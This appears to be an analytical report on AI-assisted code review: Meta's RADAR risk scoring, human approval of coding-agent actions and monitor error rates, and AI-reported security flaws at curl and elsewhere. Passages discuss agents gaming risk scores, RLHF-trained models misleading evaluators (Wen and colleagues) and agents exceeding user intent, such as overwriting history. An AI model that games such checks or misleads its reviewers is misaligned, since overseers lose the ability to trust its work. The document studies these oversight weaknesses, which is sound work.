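For the version based on a language model, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*) started with a model already trained on Meta's past code changes. They trained it further on changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. Given a new change's title, code and test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change, the model predicts the label. The probability it assigns to "1" is the score.

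Incidents were rare in the test data from July to October 2023, with 305 incidents compared to 181,052 ordinary changes, or about 0.17%. Abreu and colleagues ranked the changes by risk score and counted how many of the incident-causing ones fell in the riskiest part. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Riskiest share of changes | Share of incident-causing changes it held | Its incident rate compared with the rest |
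|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 6.7 times as high |
| 10% | 42.3% | 6.6 times as high |
| 50% | 88.5% | 7.7 times as high |

The model also did well in a second organisation whose changes it had not trained on, so its score ranks changes better than chance. But the half it ranked as safer, which RADAR's 50% threshold admits, still contained 11.5% of the changes that caused incidents.

Peer review was standard at Meta when these data were collected, so the model learned which changes cause incidents *after* a person has read them. Some kinds of change may have a good record because reviewers reliably catch their faults. Those changes would get low scores, and RADAR would then remove the review that had kept them safe. This mattered less during a freeze, because the score only decided when a change could land, but in RADAR it helps decide whether anybody reads the change.

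### What Meta reports

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and that RADAR's changes had one fiftieth the incident rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The paper calculates revert and incident rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not land. If none of those were reverted or caused incidents, the rates for the changes RADAR did land would be 1.6 times as high, with a revert rate about half that of other changes and an incident rate about one thirty-first. If people landed many of the 200,000, the reported rates partly measure human review. RADAR's record looks good in either case, but the exact fractions are uncertain.

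The paper also says that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's (4.3 times as long), which would be a cut of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be a cut of about 70%. The paper gives neither median, so readers can't tell which is right.

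The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%, which is possible and smaller than the other figure. Medians cannot simply be added or subtracted, but the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the saving came from outside review. For example, an automated change can land as soon as it is approved, while a person may leave an approved change until the next day.

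Meta also relaxed a risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold increased approvals without making the system less safe. Their figures don't establish either claim, because they give no approval rate from before Meta relaxed the threshold, and their revert and incident rates cover all 535,290 reviews without separating the periods before and after. If the score works, the newly admitted changes were riskier than those already passing, so incidents should have more than doubled if the number of changes doubled. The increase may have been too small to matter, but its size can't be determined from the pooled figures.

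It is also unclear how much RADAR has helped human reviewers keep up. It takes changes out of their queue, but Adams and colleagues leave its longer-term effect on the backlog to future work.

### Is automatic review as safe as human review?

RADAR selects changes that its checks predict to be safe and leaves the rest to human reviewers. The changes it approves should therefore cause fewer incidents than those people review, even if its review does nothing to prevent them.

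Adams and colleagues supply numbers that show how strong this effect can be. They describe a score that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Imagine 100,000 changes, of which 200 cause incidents:

| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 80 | 0.09% |

The unflagged group has an incident rate 13.5 times lower without any automatic review, so sorting alone produces the difference. RADAR also excludes sensitive code, favours simple kinds of edit and admits only runbooks with no recent incidents. If those filters lowered the rate by a further factor of about four, the combined reduction would be more than fiftyfold. Selection may not explain the whole result, but it could, so a ratio of one to fifty is not evidence that the reviewer model does a human reviewer's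 job.

Selection also makes the human-reviewed changes look worse. In Abreu and colleagues' data, taking the safest half of changes out of human review would leave the rest with an incident rate 77% above the old average, even if reviewers worked exactly as before.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, found that changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were more likely to cause incidents. Experienced engineers sense which changes are dangerous and give them extra scrutiny, which catches some faults but not all. The researchers therefore did not conclude that review causes outages, and they refused to deploy a model whose results seemed to imply that developers should cut reviews or testing. Several of them later worked on the RADAR paper, in which human-reviewed changes again had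 more incidents than changes without human review.

According to a footnote in the RADAR paper, domain experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more direct evidence, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong, and the paper doesn't say how they decided. The footnote also covers only incidents. A reviewer might have prevented some of the reverts, which were more common, or noticed code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

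A fairer comparison would include only low-risk changes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, reports such a comparison for the company's own system. A model labels each pull request high or low risk, and low-risk ones can merge without a human reviewer, though their authors may still ask for one. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two of the 513 (0.39%) that a person reviewed.

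The repository's usual revert rate had been 1.7%, more than four times that of the low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. Both figures come from work with human review, so the gap is probably mostly because low-risk changes were less likely to be reverted anyway, though the lower rate is based on only two reverts. The comparison between skipped and reviewed pull requests is also inconclusive. If review made no difference, there would still be about a 19% chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%. Authors may also have asked for review when they were unsure of their work, which would make the reviewed group riskier.

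Vercel's figures better support another argument for systems like RADAR, which is that they free people for harder work. Before the change, people had approved more than half of pull requests without a comment. Afterwards, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are before-and-after figures from one repository. People can still miss problems when they have time to review. The one rollback in the experiment that caused an incident involved a change that the model had flagged as high risk and a person had approved.

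Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their comparison. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and its rules and the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout. Other changes may have coincided with the new threshold. Engineers can blame the wrong change when several land close together, sometimes revert a change only as a precaution, and may fix a fault without recording an incident. Meta also has unusually thorough testing and gradual releases, so a company without them might get worse results from the same funnel. Adams and colleagues still write in the abstract that automation can reduce bottlenecks "without compromising production safety".

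### What a randomised trial would add

Meta could take changes that RADAR would approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the rates of reverts and incidents in the two halves. The halves would be equally risky on average, so any difference would come from human review.

Meta has already run such a trial on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For one half, the system added a reviewer and showed authors a warning, which they could override, if they tried to land a change without resolving the risk. In that half, reviewers left 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, while the time from publication to landing rose by only 0.45%. So random assignment is practical at Meta, at least for extra scrutiny.

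A trial for low-risk changes would have to be much larger because incidents are rare. Suppose 0.2% of ordinary changes cause incidents and RADAR's rate is one fiftieth of that, or 0.004%. If human review would halve RADAR's rate to 0.002%, a trial would need about 1.2 million changes in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People would have to review every change in one group, which is the work RADAR was meant to spare them.

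A trial that counted reverts would be smaller, because reverts are more common. Meta could use even fewer resources by having people read a random few thousand changes that RADAR had approved, before the changes land and without telling the readers about the approval. The number of serious faults they found would give a minimum estimate of RADAR's false accepts, because reviewers miss faults too.

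### If agents learn what scores as low-risk

The score was trained on changes from people who mostly weren't trying to influence it, but people have already begun to do so. Abreu and colleagues say that when a change's score is too high during a freeze, its author must modify the change to lower the score before landing it, and that the review tool lists reasons for the score and ways to reduce it. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% relative to the control group. Authors whose changes fell below the threshold didn't need the additional reviewer.

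Meta wants some of this, such as when an author makes a change safer by adding a way to switch off a new feature. But a change can also get a lower score without getting safer, because the model reads the title and test plan as well as the code. Paraspatki and colleagues warn that the score is a model's output and not an observed risk, and they did not measure whether their intervention prevented any incidents.

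Agents could exploit this gap much more, since they can retry with so little effort. If engineers keep the runbook prompts whose changes land most often, or train a model with approval as the reward, they will select for whatever gets past the score and the reviewer model. Meta plans to have agents generate changes that reduce risk. If it judges those agents by how far the score falls, it will reward them for lowering the score even if incidents don't fall. None of these papers reports that agents at Meta have learned to exploit the gap.

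The 60-day record is RADAR's best protection because it is based partly on what happened after changes landed. An agent whose harmless-looking changes cause an incident loses its automatic approval. But the record is slow to reflect problems, and it misses damage that causes neither an incident nor a revert, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The record also counts how often people reject a runbook's changes, and there is less of this evidence as people review fewer of those changes.

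Meta could watch for the problem by tracking the incident rate among changes with the same score. If agents were learning to lower the score without lowering the risk, that rate would rise. Because incidents are so rare among low-scoring changes, the rise might take months to show. Regular human review of a random sample would probably reveal the problem sooner.

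## What people catch when they approve agent work

Researchers can measure how many flaws reviewers miss by giving them work with known flaws. In the experiments that report a figure, people missed between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the flawed work. They missed the most when flaws were rare and nobody had told them to look for them.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A person reviews a pull request after the agent has finished, but many coding agents also ask for approval while they work. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. A bad command can delete data or send a password to an outsider without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a later code review would miss it.

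Users approve almost every permission prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

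In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, as reported by the news site The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people interrupt only for problems they notice, so the figures don't measure how many they miss.

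Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention after many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

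Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

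### What an approval rate can and can't show

A 97% approval rate looks like inattention, but the right rate depends on how many requests are bad. Suppose that a user receives 1,000 requests and approves 970:

| Bad requests | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 27 | 17 |
| 100 | At most 30 | 0 or more | At least 70 |

The first user is careful and the second is close to clicking at random, yet both approve 97%. Only in the third row does the approval rate alone prove that something is wrong, because a user who rejects 30 requests can't have stopped 100 bad ones. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are bad, and *g* and *a* are again the shares of good and bad ones that the check accepts,

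approval rate = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *a*

The approval rate is one number and there are three unknowns, so it can't reveal *a*, the false accept rate.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely. However, users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while most routine commands give them no reason to object, so some of the gap would exist even if they read both with equal care.

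### One dangerous command per session

To measure *a* directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

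Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers stopped six. Adding these testers as a second layer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, so the two layers tended to miss the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have approved actions more readily than people do at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making automatic approval the default on most paid plans in August 2026. Still, the gap is very large, and the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue.

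The check is a reviewer model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about the flagged ones before it decides. Anthropic's earlier account gives these error rates:

| Test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
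|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real mistakes by agents trying to help. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to have its history overwritten.

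Anthropic acknowledged that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is compatible with the experiment, which compared the check with typical users rather than careful ones.

### Reviewing finished work

In other experiments, people were asked to look for errors and had minutes instead of seconds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company each checked eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Four of the answers came with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. The other four came with an improved display that listed the task's requirements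 and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

The improved display raised accuracy only from 73% to 77%. The breakdown of responses implies that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. They found errors faster with the improved display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a clearer display can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it better.

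*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed visibly, and some contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

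A failed test stops bad code whether or not a person is watching, so human review is most useful for defects that pass the tests. If people look closely only after something has visibly failed, they will miss many of the same defects as the tests, which weakens layered checking.

People notice even less when they have no reason to suspect the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tampered with an agent so that it would mislead its users, then gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks to do with its help, such as choosing the best job applicant. Only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and examine it too little.

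Participants caught about half of the errors when half of the answers were wrong and they knew their job was to judge the answers, but around a tenth when the problem was rare and unannounced. The studies differ in many other ways, but approving an agent's work day after day is more like the second situation.

### When training rewards human approval

These experiments used ordinary mistakes, planted flaws or deliberate tampering. An agent may also have learned in training to make mistakes that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard training method. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

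Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with scores learned from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
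| Questions, with scores learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with scores from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When writing programs, it produced code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy.

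The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval. There were too few human ratings to train on, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. Nobody instructed either model to mislead. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled evaluators far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed score rather than the training method. The models were tiny by current standards and the time limits were short, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's agents. But the same problem can arise whenever a reviewer, human or automated, has predictable blind spots and a model is rewarded more for getting past them.

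### Help from a model critic

If people miss too many problems on their own, a model could point them out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this idea with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in AI-written code, and other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. However, many of their reviews were short, and some reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved.

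Contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews of naturally occurring bugs when they had CriticGPT's comments. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and the contractors removed only some of these false reports. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT made more false claims than contractors working alone. They made fewer than CriticGPT alone, which was their advantage over it, since their reviews were no more comprehensive.

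McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique did so for 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and the critique may have swayed the second rater.

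Later evidence is less encouraging for skilled reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The reviews redirected the experts' attention without saving them time or making them more confident. An expert may have less to gain from AI reviews than a contractor who doesn't know the library. The CriticGPT experiment also used short pieces of code, while serious bugs in real projects may span many files.

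### Evidence attached to the request

The best-tested remedy is to show reviewers more of the information they need. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless in isolation. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoices into that file.

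Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
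| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance. The two fullest displays also took about twice as long as the short description and were noticeably more tiring.

More information also made people reject more good requests, which matters when bad ones are rare. If these rates held for 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, switching from the short description to the organised display would stop about six more bad requests but also reject about 57 more good ones. That may be worthwhile for payments, but probably not for routine file edits.

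Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, because people saw them as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check.

### Smaller changes

The evidence for breaking work into smaller pieces is less direct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, but neither that survey nor the one by Newman and colleagues measured what people catch.

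Hossain and colleagues' results are a partial test, since half of their bad requests came from 12-step workflows. People with the full log approved 20 of the 60 bad requests from these workflows and 19 of the 60 from shorter ones, so length made almost no difference. But a long workflow isn't the same as a large code change, and an experiment on code would need to plant the same flaw in changes of different sizes.

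### Fewer prompts

A system could also ask for approval only on consequential steps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine request uses up attention that reviewers will need for dangerous ones, so asking about every step can be less safe than asking about fewer. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

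However, people may not read approval prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model's automatic review. A third group began by setting standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

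The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the third group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. Perhaps people relaxed because they thought their rules were already protecting them. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

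*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of oversight methods for computer-using agents. There too, the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they could correct them. Reducing the number of prompts may still be worthwhile because it saves time, but an organisation that wants better decisions has to measure decision quality separately.

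### Planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' false accept rate by planting flaws in the work they see, as Anthropic did with its testers. The planted items must be harmless, and the system must prevent them from taking effect if someone approves them. The share of planted items that reviewers approve is an estimate of the rate.

A team needs to plant many flaws to estimate its catch rate precisely. If it catches eight of 20, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and if it catches 40 of 100, the range is still about 31% to 50%. The planted flaws must also resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs in their data. A team using such bugs would underestimate how well its reviewers catch ordinary mistakes.

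Planted errors can also serve as practice. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a course that put small, realistic bugs into AI-written code to make students inspect, test and repair it. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the participants who perceived the risk said the experience had made them more cautious. But most of the same participants had felt confident about spotting AI risks, so a better test would be whether they catch more errors next time.

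Reviewers who expect planted flaws may read more closely and so catch more real flaws too. The catch rate measured while flaws are being planted would then be higher than the rate when they aren't, so a team that relies on this closer reading has to keep planting flaws.

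## Confirming security flaws reported by AI

Reviewers judge an agent's work better when it comes with evidence, and in security research that evidence can be very strong. An agent that reports a vulnerability, meaning a flaw an attacker could use, can attach a test that makes the program crash. Its maintainers can then run the test instead of arguing about the report. They still have to decide how serious the flaw is and write a safe fix, and in 2026 agents found flaws much faster than people could assess or fix them.

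### What happened at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. A small team handles its security reports, and until early 2026 it paid a bounty for valid ones.

Many of the reports in 2025 were what Stenberg calls AI slop, which looked plausible but was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the same imbalance at other projects, where a false report takes almost no effort to write but a lot of time to answer. In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg described several attempts to stop such reports. A form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. People banned from reporting could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not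 enough, and the project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

Within weeks the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April almost every report involved AI and slop was no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as in 2024, before the slop. Asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (bagder, 2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other projects, including Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better tools mattered more than the end of curl's bounty.

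The better reports made more work for the curl team. By May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The team can close a false report once someone has refuted it, but a true one needs a fix and a test, and a vulnerability also needs a public advisory. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the team had confirmed 81.

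Most AI-reported flaws at curl turn out to be less serious than the report claims. The table shows three searches of its code.

| Search | Issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| The security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 within about a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The Mythos report labelled all five of its findings "confirmed", which amused Stenberg (2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*) because only the AI had confirmed them. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the curl team needed a few hours to establish that three findings described behaviour that was already documented and a fourth was an ordinary bug.

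The November batch was more accurate about the code. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg classed 36 of the 45 findings as ordinary bugs, which brought the total that identified something worth fixing to 41 (91%). Three were not bugs at all. One had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote the post.

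### From an agent's finding to a fix

The largest search with public figures is Anthropic's. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and it has used this and other Claude models to search open-source software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the process:

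1. The model ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate agents each take a file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report with a demonstration.
3. Another agent, running the same model, judges whether the report is real and important enough to pursue.
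4. People at an outside security firm reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write to the maintainers.
5. The maintainers make their own assessment, write a fix and release it.

The third step uses the same model as the second, so the two may share blind spots, as Afoud and Wu's worker and judge did. The demonstration is a more independent check. For memory errors, the researchers run it with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues say such tools separate real bugs from invented ones perfectly. Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox bugs they sent it, which an earlier model had found.

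The May counts come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November counts come from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
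| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Six outside firms did the reviews, and by November they had covered about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. But 63% of the reports that maintainers received had not been through it, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. For those reports, the maintainer is the first independent person to check the agent's work.

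Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear it even if no new reports arrived. Some of these flaws will never need a patch, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But maintainers received more reports than the table shows, because Anthropic removed many findings from the November totals after discovering that they duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

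Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. When it was published, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that take longer to fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

### How far experts agree with the model

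In April, the outside experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called this result impressive but incomplete, because it doesn't include how many false alarms the model produces before anyone filters its output.

In a larger sample in May, experts agreed less often with the model's severity ratings. They had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical. That is about 69% of the real flaws, compared with the roughly 90% expected from the April rate. The April sample may have contained a different mix of flaws, but the larger sample is probably the better guide to how reliable the model's high and critical ratings are.

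By November, the firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. This rate may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic first sends the firms the flaws that look most serious. The firms also count a flaw as valid if the maintainers already knew about it or are unlikely to fix it. At curl, a similar share of the November findings were real, but only 11% met the project's standard for a vulnerability. Other projects might accept a larger share, because curl's code has been examined unusually thoroughly and the team had recently raised its standard.

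### What a working demonstration saves

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them real, and a person needs an hour to read and assess each one, or 1,000 hours in total. If every report includes a demonstration that runs in five seconds, a machine can run them all in under an hour and a half, leaving about 100 reports for a person to assess. Maintainers can use the demonstration to verify a claim without trusting whoever made it, as they could with a computer-checked proof.

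According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*, Mozilla's early audits of Firefox with language models produced too many false reports to be useful on a large scale. Its later agents wrote and ran test cases, so Mozilla could discard guesses that didn't reproduce without anyone having to read them.

Machine checking saves people time only on false reports, so it saves less as reports improve. People still have to rate the severity of real flaws and perhaps fix them. For example, an Anthropic researcher reported a serious memory flaw in curl on 15 September with a ready-to-run demonstration. The curl team confirmed it within hours, but the fix didn't reach users until 14 October, even though the team had cut two weeks from its release schedule.

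A crash also proves only that something went wrong. It doesn't show whether an attacker could cause it in practice, or whether the documentation already warns against what the test does. Other flaws, such as a login check that admits the wrong user, cause no crash, so someone has to specify what the program should have done.

An agent scored on the number of failures it can demonstrate can game the score by finding failures that no user would ever meet. Stenberg complains of reports that combine curl's options in sequences unlikely to occur in real use. There is no evidence that the agents learned to do this from being scored that way. A machine check would accept such reports because the behaviour is real, so rejecting them takes somebody who knows how people use curl.

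### Where the queue forms

Suppose researchers find five real flaws a week in a group of projects. Security firms can assess 20 a week and maintainers can fix six, so no backlog forms. Suppose AI then raises the number found to 50 a week, after machines have removed the false reports.

| Per week | Before | Ten times the findings | Three times the triage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 5 | 50 | 50 |
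| Assessed by firms | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Growth of the queue for assessment | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Growth of the queue for fixes | 0 | 14 | 44 |

Finding ten times as many flaws produces one extra fix a week. Tripling triage, the work of assessing and sorting reports, moves the queue from the firms to the maintainers and adds no fixes, but it does help the maintainers choose which flaws to fix. If one flaw in ten is serious, five of the 50 found each week are serious, and the maintainers have time to fix all five. Firms that assess a random 20 of the 50 will identify only two of the serious flaws on average. If they assess all 50, they will identify all five, and the 44 flaws left unfixed each week will be minor.

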